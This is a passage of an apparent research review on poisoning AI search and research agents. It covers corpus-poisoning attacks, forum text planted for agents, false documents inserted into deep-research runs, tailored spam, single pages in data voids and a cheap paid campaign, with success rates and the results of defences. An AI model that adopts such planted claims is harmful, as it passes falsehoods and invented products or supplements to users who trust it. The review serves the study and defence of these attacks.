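|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could tell which source was more reliable, but the effect of this knowledge on their choices ranged from none to total. Newer models are not consistently better or worse at weighing evidence, and even a single model's score depends on how the test is arranged. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 0.7 points in one test of independence and 42.3 points in another. When a trusted record settled the matter, all six models chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

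Repetition had much less influence here than in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved the choice by 2.0 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same report moved it by 5.7, while adding a report based on a separate observation moved it by 58.7. This is encouraging, but the scenarios stated where each report came from. Web pages planted by the same author would not be labeled that way, so a model that gives more weight to independent evidence could still treat them as independent.

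### What fixed collections leave out

All of these experiments start with the planted text already in the collection. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by citing an estimate that a manipulator could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and some collections accept text from strangers. But the published success rates apply only to planted text that reaches the collection. If editors removed four out of five planted texts before the system copied the pages, a 97% success rate would fall to about 19%.

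The collections are also tiny compared with the web, although size may matter less than how many correct documents compete with the false ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues added more texts with correct answers to the standard collections. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. The rate for a version of CorruptRAG fell less, from 88% to 50% on Natural Questions. Qian enlarged a collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages while keeping the number of relevant passages per question roughly constant, and success fell only from 59.8% to 41.5%. The standard tests therefore probably exaggerate the risk for questions that many good pages answer. They may be more accurate for data voids, which are topics with little correct text.

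Working systems also process documents in ways that many experiments skip. They usually split long documents into pieces before indexing them, and many re-rank the pieces afterwards. *Confundo* (2026) points out that researchers often test attacks on documents too short to need splitting. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives the split:

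$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{similarity of the best piece to the question}}{\text{similarity of the whole document to the question}}$$

Splitting PoisonedRAG documents into the smallest pieces tested gave a median retention of 0.319. None reached 0.70, the level at which re-rankers reliably kept a piece. However, an attack that the researchers designed with splitting in mind had a median of 0.807, so splitting offers little protection against a manipulator who expects it. The original PoisonedRAG texts were only a few dozen words long, and most systems would not split them. Splitting therefore mainly weakens attacks that spread false claims through longer pages.

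A preliminary test in *Semantic Chameleon* used 156,000 documents from a large network security company. Attacks carried over from other collections failed every time. When the attacks were adapted to the company's documents, the system retrieved the planted text every time, usually in first or second place. Adapting an attack this way may be difficult for an outsider who has never seen the private collection, but it would not be difficult for an employee.

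The experiments also simplify the questions that users ask. Zou and colleagues chose questions with short factual answers because these are easy to score. People also ask AI search products for advice and comparisons. Those answers may run to several paragraphs, and may mention a false claim but cast doubt on it. Qian notes that SilentRetrieval's tests do not cover such longer tasks.

Many of the tested models are old. All eight in the PoisonedRAG experiment are long out of date, and Qian's 2026 study used Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and two other small models of similar age. Jung and colleagues provide the best evidence that newer models are also vulnerable. Averaged over seven defences, their CamoDocs attack succeeded for 61.8% of questions on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But these are smaller models in their families, the attack used ten texts per question, and the researchers tested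 both models only on HotpotQA, where CamoDocs works best. On the open model Qwen3-8B, its average success rate was 62.9% for HotpotQA, 35.4% for Natural Questions and 25.0% for MS-MARCO.

Old questions can also make manipulation look harder than it is, because models have learned many of the answers in training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly without documents and only 49.1% with them. Qian found that SilentRetrieval tended to fail on well-established facts such as the speed of light, where the model answered from its training rather than from the planted text. On NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events, Llama 3.1 8B got only 3.3% right without documents. When users ask about a new product or yesterday's news, the model similarly has no learned answer to check the documents against.

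## Simulated tampering with the search results of research agents

A fixed collection cannot show whether a misleading text would turn up in a real web search, and publishing false text to find out would expose real users to it. Researchers who study search agents therefore often simulate the tampering. The agent queries a real search engine, and a program changes the results before the agent receives them. The agent gets what it would have received if somebody had edited a page, but no page is actually changed. Researchers can also run the same question with the program off to get unaltered results.

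Some programs that simulate tampering add text to a page only when the search engine returns that page, so the agent still has to find it unaided. Others insert a new document into the results, which assumes that a manipulator has already planted a document that ranks high enough to appear there. The success rate for inserted documents therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to get a page into the results.

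### Editing pages that agents already retrieve

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, of Cornell Tech, studied edited documents. They used 11 topics on which people often want advice from strangers, such as cancelling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software or finding somewhere for brunch. The three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) searched Google through the same interface and wrote their reports with the older GPT-4o-mini.

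The researchers first recorded what the agents retrieved without tampering. About a fifth of the results were user-generated pages, and more than half of these came from Reddit. Each agent had at least 10 topics, out of 11, in which it retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions, and STORM retrieved one page for 16 questions. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of these recurring pages, so a single edit could affect people who asked different questions and used different agents.

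Zhang and colleagues then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to search result snippets, which normally have about 25 words. They tried this with one page per topic, with three, and with every page of one forum.

| Agent | Reports naming the invention: one page altered | Three pages | Whole forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 30.7% | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| STORM | 37.1% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
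| OmniThink | 21.7% | 32.8% | 20.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the added text. In its tables, that range is the share of reports that named the invention among runs in which the text reached the agent. Triedman said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* (June 2026) that 13 words can make agents produce spam "pretty consistently". That is a little strong for an edit to one page, since 63–78% of the reports did not name the invention. But a manipulator would probably be satisfied with getting into a fifth of all reports on a topic by paying for one short comment.

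The agents differed because they process search results differently. Co-STORM merges everything it retrieves, so it always cited the altered page after receiving the text. STORM simulates several researchers with different perspectives, and some of them ignored the altered page. OmniThink cuts its material into pieces and keeps only the three closest in meaning to each section of the report, so it often dropped the added text. This also explains the last column, where altering the whole forum exposed OmniThink to the text in 86.4% of runs, but only 23.1% of those reports named the invention. OmniThink selects text for relevance and not credibility, so its protection is partly accidental.

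Results differed between topics for two reasons. Exposure was high for subjects that people discuss on forums, such as dating apps and subscriptions, and there was none for weight-loss supplements, where the agents rarely retrieved the same user-generated page twice. Some inventions also seemed more convincing than others. After exposure, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown towing firm fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown currency arouses suspicion. This explanation is plausible, but each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so the rates for individual topics are rough.

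Thirteen words make up about a third of an altered snippet, so the researchers also tested whether a longer text would still have an effect within a full discussion. They added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads. This text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. The effect was weaker with the extra material, but 18.3% to 30.7% of reports still named the invention when three pages were altered.

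After moderators of forums about medical supplements reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on Co-STORM. They took 460 questions from posts in such forums, mostly about substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved, and added text promoting a compound that does not exist. The text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound. The rate was lower than in the main test because the questions varied more and the altered pages came up less often. The result is still worrying because following a bad supplement recommendation could harm a person's health.

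For commercial agents, the researchers could only count citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from a December 2025 preview of Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research. Gemini cited 102 of these pages for more than one question on the same topic. Text added to such pages could therefore reach Gemini's users, but the study does not show that it would change a report. OpenAI's low figure does not prove that its agent is safe, because the count leaves out uncited pages.

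### Getting agents to accept a false conclusion

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in July whether an agent would reach a false conclusion about the subject it was researching. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, wrote a false conclusion for each and checked it against authoritative sources. One conclusion relied on a feature that a chemistry program does not have. They then used a language model to generate documents supporting these conclusions and inserted the documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's report endorsed the false conclusion.

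Without the inserted documents, no report did so. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. The zero rate is not very informative, because an agent is unlikely to invent the same non-existent software feature by itself. The rate after insertion matters more, and it hardly depended on the number of documents, peaking at 61.0% with three and falling slightly with four or five.

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with search tools, including the three that later ran the agents, to check each document. They kept only the documents that all five classed as misleading. The models could therefore recognise a misleading document when checking it was their only task, but they often failed to do so during a long research project.

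*DRNOISE* (2026), another study from July, suggests one possible reason. Its 100 questions require an agent to combine several business records, such as delivery logs and safety certificates, from a fixed collection. Adding one false summary that directly stated a wrong answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. The model also made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, although it had always found at least one truthful record. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly despite the false summary. It could weigh the evidence but often stopped searching too soon. The test favours the falsehood because no truthful document states the answer directly. Replacing one set of records with a truthful report that stated the answer raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 63 out of 100.

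In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived in the first search and in 85.5% when they arrived just before writing began. When the documents arrive early, further research probably gives an agent a chance to find better information. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey from November, notes that an agent's follow-up searches often dilute the influence of a single false page. An outside manipulator cannot normally choose when an agent will read a page, however, so the 85.5% rate reflects unlucky timing more than a realistic attack.

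A document's position in the list had almost no effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. In both cases the documents were already among the results that the agent read, so this does not mean that search ranking is unimportant. *The Synthetic Web* (March 2026) found that one plausible false article in the top position was enough to mislead leading models, but its finding does not cover lower positions.

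The apparent source of a document had a moderate effect. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions succeeded in 61.0% of cases, compared with 46.2% for those attributed to obscure ones. Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, had told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. The Cornell experiment did not test this claim, because it altered only user-generated pages. The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that he overstated the similarity.

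Gemini Deep Research distinguished much more sharply between sources. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents seemed to come from prestigious institutions and in only 8% when they seemed to come from obscure ones. With a single prestigious document, the rate was 27%. But Zhu and colleagues could not insert anything into Gemini's web searches, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. An agent may reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a stranger's web page. The result shows that Gemini can accept false documents, but not that it would have found or accepted them on the web.

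### Being misled and giving up

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test in which agents searched a stored copy of 197 million web pages, a setting between a fixed collection and the live web. Each search returned five results, and a forged document appeared among them only if it was similar enough to the query to outrank genuine pages. The five models answered three sets of 100 questions that each required combining several facts.

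They compared a crude attack, which swapped a fact in a genuine document, with two more elaborate ones. AuthChain, an existing method, tailors one document to the question. Their own method, CREO, revises its approach based on which forgeries worked. They also tested each attack after warning the agents about the kinds of forgery in use. The table averages their results across the 15 combinations of model and question set, using CREO's first round.

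| Attack | Adopted the forgery | Declined to answer | Adopted after a warning | Declined after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped fact | 8.9% | 12.1% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| AuthChain | 51.1% | 4.7% | 23.9% | 13.6% |
| CREO | 26.7% | 47.9% | 17.3% | 44.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CREO is the strongest attack, but that ranking depends on counting refusals as successes. The older AuthChain got agents to adopt a falsehood almost twice as often. CREO mainly made them decline to answer, which the researchers had instructed them to do when documents clearly conflicted.

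The agents also failed to use knowledge they already had. Qwen3-Max answered 74% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents. When a CREO forgery was competing for a place in its search results, it gave a correct answer that was not influenced by the forgery only 20% of the time. The researchers had told the agents to answer strictly from the documents they retrieved, which probably contributed to the drop.

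### Whether stronger models help

Zhu and colleagues used Intern-S1-Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which scored 22, 34 and 44 on a general index of AI capability. The table shows separately how often each agent retrieved a false document and how often it then adopted the conclusion, with up to three documents inserted.

| Agent and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted it after retrieval | Adopted it overall |
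|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

The model with the middle score resisted best in both agents. The weakest model was the most easily persuaded, but in WebThinker it did better overall than the strongest one because it retrieved the false documents less often. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

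In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in June. They asked for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three search results with material promoting a chosen brand. The share of cases in which a model endorsed the brand ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Within a family, the more capable model usually resisted better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro endorsed the brand in 9.1% of cases and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 20.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed it in 12.5%, compared with Sonnet's 0.0%. Capability did not reliably predict resistance across families, since Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.2%) did much worse than the small GPT-5.4-nano (6.4%).

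DeepSeek-V4 Pro appears in both studies, with an attack success rate of 9.1% in one and 60% to 65% in the other. The difference must come from the tasks, the documents and the agents built around the model. An agent that recommends products has genuine brands to choose from, while an agent with a specialised research question may find nothing that addresses the false claim. A single attack success rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the test.

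A nearly perfect score can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the promoted brand in only 0.8% of the main cases, but when Chen and colleagues promoted invented add-ons for AI agents, it recommended 17 of 18. The larger GPT-5.5 recommended 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, but it also rejected OpenClaw, a genuine open-source assistant, or its add-ons in 8 of 10 runs without tampering.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off between two Qwen models. Against CREO's first round, Qwen-Turbo adopted the forgery in 51.0% of cases and the more capable Qwen3-Max in 29.7%. But Qwen3-Max declined to answer so often that it gave fewer correct answers than Qwen-Turbo (13.0% compared with 25.7%).

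The studies also disagree about whether several false documents work better than one. Zhu and colleagues found that extra documents made little difference, but their documents all supported the same detailed conclusion, so the first may have accounted for most of the effect. Chen and colleagues found that success against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% to 77% as the number of apparently separate sources grew from one to three, while copies of the same source added almost nothing. They ran this comparison on only one model, and others may respond differently. In the tables of Schuster and colleagues, however, repetition alone was enough to change a model's answer.

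### Whether warnings help

General advice to check sources helps somewhat. When Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, adoption fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. A similar warning from Chen and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. A general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score in *DRNOISE* from 12 to 28 out of 100.

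Specific warnings work better. GPT-5.4 scored 64 and 67 with two versions of an instruction to distinguish summaries from the underlying records. This instruction nearly reveals the trick, and the researchers do not present it as a realistic defence. Wang and colleagues' warnings, which described the attacker's own strategies, cut GLM-5.1's adoption of AuthChain forgeries from 43.0% to 5.7%, but Qwen-Turbo's only from 63.0% to 42.7%. A real operator would rarely know these strategies in advance, and a manipulator could change methods once the warning was in place.

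### What simulation cannot show

These experiments begin after the manipulator has put the text on a page and the search engine has found it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long their text would have survived on a real forum. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove they are human. In the same article, Zhang argued that moderators can hardly distinguish a planted restaurant tip from a real one. Both can be right, because Reddit may catch coordinated accounts and still miss a single comment. Moderation also varies widely between sites. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor's hundreds of invented articles about Russian history stayed up for more than a decade.

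The effect of moderation and indexing on the success rate could be large. If $s$ is the probability that the text survives and $v$ the probability that the search engine then shows it, Co-STORM's mention rate for one altered page becomes

$$\Pr(M) = s \times v \times 0.307$$

If both probabilities were one half, the rate would fall from 30.7% to about 7.7%. Nobody has measured either probability for these pages, so the example shows only how much the rate depends on them.

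The value of $v$ is particularly uncertain in the Cornell study. The program put the added words directly into the snippet, but a real search engine chooses which part of a page to show there and might never choose a comment at the bottom of a long thread. The test with complete threads avoids this assumption but assumes that agents can fetch the full threads. Reddit blocked the simple requests that all three agents used to fetch pages, so the researchers got the threads from an archive. They note that commercial agents with dedicated crawlers may be able to read full pages, which would make this test more relevant to them.

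Ranking is a bigger problem for the studies that insert new documents. Chen and colleagues assume that the manipulator's pages have already reached the results, and describe their figures as estimates for a controlled setting, not predictions for the live web. Their stored results cannot reproduce competition from other sites or a search engine's preference for fresh pages. Wang and colleagues make forgeries compete for a place in the results, but only on similarity in meaning. Commercial search engines also consider signals such as a site's reputation, which a new page usually lacks.

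Simulated changes also take effect at once, whereas on the real web moderators may remove an edit before a search engine has indexed it.

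## Experiments on live commercial search products

In 2024, two teams manipulated commercial AI search products by hiding instructions in web pages and directing the products to those pages. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues moved promoted products up almost three places on average in a Perplexity model's recommendations (*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, 2024). Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr made Microsoft's Bing Copilot 2.5 times as likely to recommend one invented camera as a comparable one (*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2024).

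The main experiments in both papers did not show whether the products would have found the pages by themselves. In three studies published in 2026, products did have to find the pages themselves, and the results seem to conflict. In one, AI search products kept out nearly all the spam that had got past Google. In the other two, products often cited false pages about things that do not exist.

### Spam that had worked on Google

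Chen and colleagues, the Fudan University team that traced the steps of ten AI search products, tested nine of them with spam already on the web. They searched Google for 11,800 terms, some popular at the time and others connected with illegal content, and saved the top 50 results for each. From these results they chose 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a search term and a spam page. The pairs covered five established kinds of spam, such as pages that repeat popular search terms and pages that mix copied news with illicit advertising. The researchers entered each term into each system three times, making 27,000 requests, and counted an attack as successful if the answer linked to the spam page.

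A system could stop the spam at three stages. It might not search at all, it might search without retrieving the page, or it might retrieve the page but leave it out of the answer's references. On average, the first stage stopped 15.7% of the attacks, the second stopped 98.2% of those that reached it, and the third stopped 85.2% of the remainder. The share that got through all three is

$$(1-0.157)\times(1-0.982)\times(1-0.852) = 0.843\times 0.018\times 0.148 \approx 0.0022$$

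or 0.22%, so the systems blocked 99.78%. Retrieval did most of the work. Only about 1.5% of the attacks were left by the time a model had to choose its references.

The systems differ widely from this average. Multiplying each system's rates gives a share of about 1.6% for Komo (a small commercial product), 0.6% for Perplexity, and zero for ChatGPT and four of the five open-source systems. ChatGPT's zero is less impressive than it looks, because it ran no search for 75.8% of the terms. It refused about three in ten of those on safety grounds and misread the rest as statements. Although this kept the spam out, a person who wanted web results would consider it a failure.

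The 99.78% figure also exaggerates the advantage over conventional search. The test included only pages that had already succeeded on Google, so Google's blocking rate was necessarily zero. A page ranked 45th on Google counted as a success, although few people scroll that far. Another conventional search engine might well have left out most of the same pages.

A check by Chen and colleagues supports this suspicion. When they entered the AI products' rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam page. Even very small changes in wording cut the spam's success rate to below 10%. The spammers had tuned their pages to particular search terms, so much of the protection seems to be a side effect of rewriting. A spammer who can predict the new wording might get around it.

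The researchers used models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5. They left out Google's AI Overviews because they could not reliably access it.

### Pages tailored to AI search

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues built 450 websites, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. They divided the sites into nine groups of 50. One group was plain, one used an old spam technique, and each of the other seven used a different technique based on what the team had learned about AI search. They then asked the AI search systems for recommendations and told them to search only the researchers' domain.

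The results, which the paper calls success rates, are each group's share of all the successes. If the techniques made no difference, each share would be about 11%. The table gives the shares at the retrieval stage.

| System | Plain pages | Old spam technique | Best tailored group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.3% | 0.0% | 28.1% |
| Komo | 8.3% | 0.0% | 30.2% |
| Open WebUI | 9.1% | 2.6% | 28.6% |
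| Khoj | 12.4% | 3.5% | 26.7% |
| Storm | 13.9% | 1.4% | 23.7% |
| Perplexica | 20.3% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT Researcher | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.2% |

Picking the best of seven groups after seeing the results makes tailoring look more effective than it is. But one technique, which changed how the text was divided, came first in five of the seven systems and got at least twice the plain pages' share in each of those five. In Storm, the same technique did worse than no tailoring. The old spam technique never beat the plain pages.

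The result is fair evidence that some page designs suit AI search better than others. It does not show how often tailored pages would appear in ordinary answers, because they competed only with the researchers' other pages. The result does not cover ChatGPT or Gemini, because the models the team used for them would not open any of the test sites.

### Invented topics on public websites

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues, a Fudan team that includes several of the same researchers, published a study of what an ordinary person could achieve by posting articles on other people's websites. They tested ten products, four mainly for the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six for the Chinese-language web (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen).

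In March 2026, 120 everyday questions put to each product yielded 17,211 citations in total. Each product cited certain sites repeatedly. The 20 most-cited sites supplied 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. Some products also favoured their owners' sites. Wenxin belongs to Baidu, and 24.4% of its citations went to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times those sites' share of citations in the other products.

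On average, eight of a product's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The team tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites, and met only low or moderate obstacles on 15. The moderators who decide whether a post may appear on a site may be thinking only of their own readers, and the AI company that decides whether to cite the post may never have examined how the site accepts posts.

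In April the researchers published 27 articles, covering three topics on nine of the sites that the products often cited. Two of the topics, an engineering concept and a keyboard, were invented. The third was the much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, for which the researchers invented evidence.

| Topic | Products that cited an article within seven days | Answers with a link to an article | Answers with a marker |
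|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% (129 of 205) | 32% (66 of 205) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% (31 of 85) | 5% (4 of 85) |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% (16 of 85) | 4% (3 of 85) |

The percentages cover only answers from a product's first citation onward. The gap between the topics is wider when all answers from the ten products over the whole week are included. If the team collected the same number of answers on each topic, about 39% of answers about the invented concept contained a link, compared with 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the programmers.

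Competition from existing material is the most natural explanation for the weak result on programmers. The keyboard fits this explanation less clearly, because it was as new to the web as the engineering concept. But the questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, so real keyboards probably competed for space in the answers. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause. They tested only one topic of each kind, and the questions differed between topics.

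Products also differed in how much of an article they repeated. Once Doubao cited the invented concept, it repeated a marker in 23 of 35 answers, and Grok did so in 17 of 32. Perplexity linked to the articles in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. DeepSeek cited none of the articles on any topic.

The follow-up tested ten more invented topics, including a shop, a toy and a television programme, and found a stronger effect. The products repeated a marker in 28.8% of answers and linked to an article in 32.4%, and the median topic reached five of the ten products. The team published only three articles per topic this time, but on the three sites that had worked best in the first round, which probably raised the rates.

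The attack failed completely on only one topic, a scented storage box. The researchers think the products misread its name, or rewrote it into something else, and so searched for the wrong thing. Evidently, query rewriting can accidentally keep out a planted article, just as it accidentally kept out much of the old spam.

### The site, the number of articles and deletion

Liu and colleagues used their five matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations to test how much the hosting site matters. They put one article from each pair on a site that the products often cited and the other on a site that the products rarely or never cited.

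In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. If either article were equally likely to appear first, this would happen about 3% of the time ($0.5^5 = 1/32$). The researchers then added more articles on the less-cited sites. In the most successful case, the products first cited the site after 20 articles. In the least successful, they cited none of the 40 articles on a self-hosted blog within a week.

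The paper's abstract describes one article on an often-cited site as having more impact than 20 others. This is a slight overstatement, because the team measured only when each side first appeared, and five pairs are too few to establish a general ratio. The evidence for the direction of the effect is still fairly convincing.

Publishing more articles on a single often-cited site seemed to increase citations much less than proportionally. One article received 24 citations across the ten products, and 20 articles on a different topic received 128. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles, however many were published.

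Deleting articles reduced their citations slowly. Liu and colleagues deleted the 27 first-round articles after the eleventh day and asked questions for four more days. Citations fell, and those on the programmers question had stopped by the twelfth day. But Doubao kept citing the deleted articles on the invented concept for all four days, and citations of the keyboard articles moved from Qwen to Yuanbao and Doubao. Stored copies and slow index updates are probably why the deleted articles were still cited. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of search agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, also reports that agents can give stale answers.

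The experiment ended too soon to show how long such citations last. An AI product may still cite a false post that a forum removes within a day or two. The minority of readers who click the link will find the post gone, which might make them suspicious.

### One purchase from a commercial provider

Companies already sell generative engine optimisation as a service. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers that advertised it, at entry prices of up to $2,500 a month. They did not check the providers' claims of success, but they bought one small campaign as a test.

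The researchers posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication, and asked a provider to promote an imaging technique that they had made up. None of the AI products or search engines they had checked beforehand returned any information about the technique. They paid $14, the lowest price on offer, for a campaign aimed at Chinese AI search. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider had published 13 articles on five public websites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated several of the markers.

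The provider used existing accounts for the articles. Their earlier posts were on unrelated commercial subjects, so a moderator who looked only for new accounts would have missed them. Sudden changes of subject, and near-identical articles appearing on several sites at once, might have revealed the campaign.

This is a single case, with one provider, one topic and one product that was fooled. It proves that the service can work and that the provider published a false claim without catching it, but it cannot show how often such campaigns succeed. The $14 price also does not apply to false answers in general, because nobody else was writing about the technique. A company that wanted to be named as the best mortgage lender would compete with thousands of established pages and many rivals trying the same thing.

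### One page in each data void

In a study that also appeared in October 2026, Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested manipulation with fewer resources. They drafted 90 false claims, kept 56 that were harmless and on which ChatGPT could find little or nothing, and published one page about each.

They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31.0% of the 504 answers. The site that hosted the page mattered more than anything else the team varied.

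| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site more than six years old (20 pages) | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| New sites that the team submitted to Google (21 pages) | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| New sites that the team left for search engines to find (15 pages) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The success rate for the first two rows together is 42.3%. The zeros in the last row probably occurred because the pages were not retrieved. The rows differ in several ways at once, including the site's age, its reputation and the help it gave to search engines, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. But the results agree with Liu and colleagues' matched pairs in that a page's location helped it more than other kinds of extra effort.

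The table suggests that the site's effect depended on the model. Gemini picked up pages on the old site about twice as often as ChatGPT did, but pages on the submitted new sites only a third as often. Differences between topics cannot explain this, because all three models answered questions about the same pages. Guerra and colleagues report no detectable difference between the three models, whose totals were close, at 33.3% for Gemini and 29.8% for each of the others. Their statistical analysis could not detect a difference that varied by site, because they assumed that the site had the same effect on every model.

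The kind of claim also made a difference. The team used five kinds of data void, taken from Golebiewski and boyd. The following rates come from adding up the team's published results for each page.

| Kind of claim | Answers in which the page appeared |
|---|---|
| A false detail about a recent event | 49% (44 of 90) |
| A newly coined term | 33% (33 of 99) |
| An old term with a new meaning | 29% (31 of 108) |
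| An unfamiliar name for a familiar idea | 27% (29 of 108) |
| A conspiracy theory | 19% (19 of 99) |

Only the first and last kinds differed clearly from the average after the researchers allowed for the other factors. The success of false details about real events is a little surprising, because the events were widely covered. But a well-covered subject can still contain a data void. For example, one page claimed that the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. People writing genuine reports about the airshow had no reason to deny this, so the product could find many good pages about the event but only one about the claim.

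The researchers suggest that the low rate for conspiracy theories may come either from safeguards triggered by loaded questions or from caution in the models, but they have not tested this.

### Optimised wording and sceptical questions

Before the main experiment, Guerra and colleagues studied which ordinary web pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited. Pages with certain features were retrieved or cited more often. For example, pages with precise technical vocabulary had more than twice the odds of being retrieved. But five of the most promising features made no detectable difference to how the planted pages performed.

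This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' contest between tailored and plain pages. The two teams tested different features, which may fully explain the difference. Or wording may matter mainly when pages compete. In the contest, hundreds of similar pages competed for the same few places in an answer, whereas in a data void only one page is available, and a product has to use it to answer at all.

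Sceptical questions did not clearly keep the planted pages out of answers either. The pages appeared in 28.0% of answers to sceptical questions, 31.0% of answers to neutral ones and 33.9% of answers to excited ones, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers could rule out that optimised wording, the choice of model or the tone of the question doubled or halved the odds of success relative to the average, but they could have missed smaller effects that would matter to users. Halving the odds would cut a 31% success rate to about 18%, so they could have missed a real reduction to, say, 23%.

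A sceptical tone did make warnings about the page more common. Of the answers that used the page's content, 26.8% included a warning. The rate was 16% for neutral questions, 25% for excited ones and 41% for sceptical ones. ChatGPT warned sceptical users in 7 of 13 cases and Gemini in 5 of 17.

The two results are more encouraging combined than separately. Answers used the page without any warning 25.0% of the time (42 of 168) when the question was neutral and 15.5% of the time (26 of 168) when it was sceptical. Guerra and colleagues reasonably conclude that scepticism helps only weakly, but asking a sceptical question takes no extra effort. However, people who already believe a claim are the least likely to ask about it that way.

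The team also tried neutral questions that used more of the planted page's vocabulary, as someone might after hearing a persuasive account of the claim. The page appeared in 38.7% of answers to these questions, compared with 31.0% for the original neutral questions. The rise was modest but occurred with all three models.

### Why old spam fails and invented topics succeed

The blocking rate of 99.78% and the success rate of 31.0% come from very different situations. The old spam often had little to do with the search term. It had to displace relevant pages, and the model could drop it as off-topic or illicit. The planted pages answered the question directly, looked respectable and had almost no competing pages. A product that ranks pages by relevance would reject most of the spam and accept most of the planted pages without needing to judge whether either was true.

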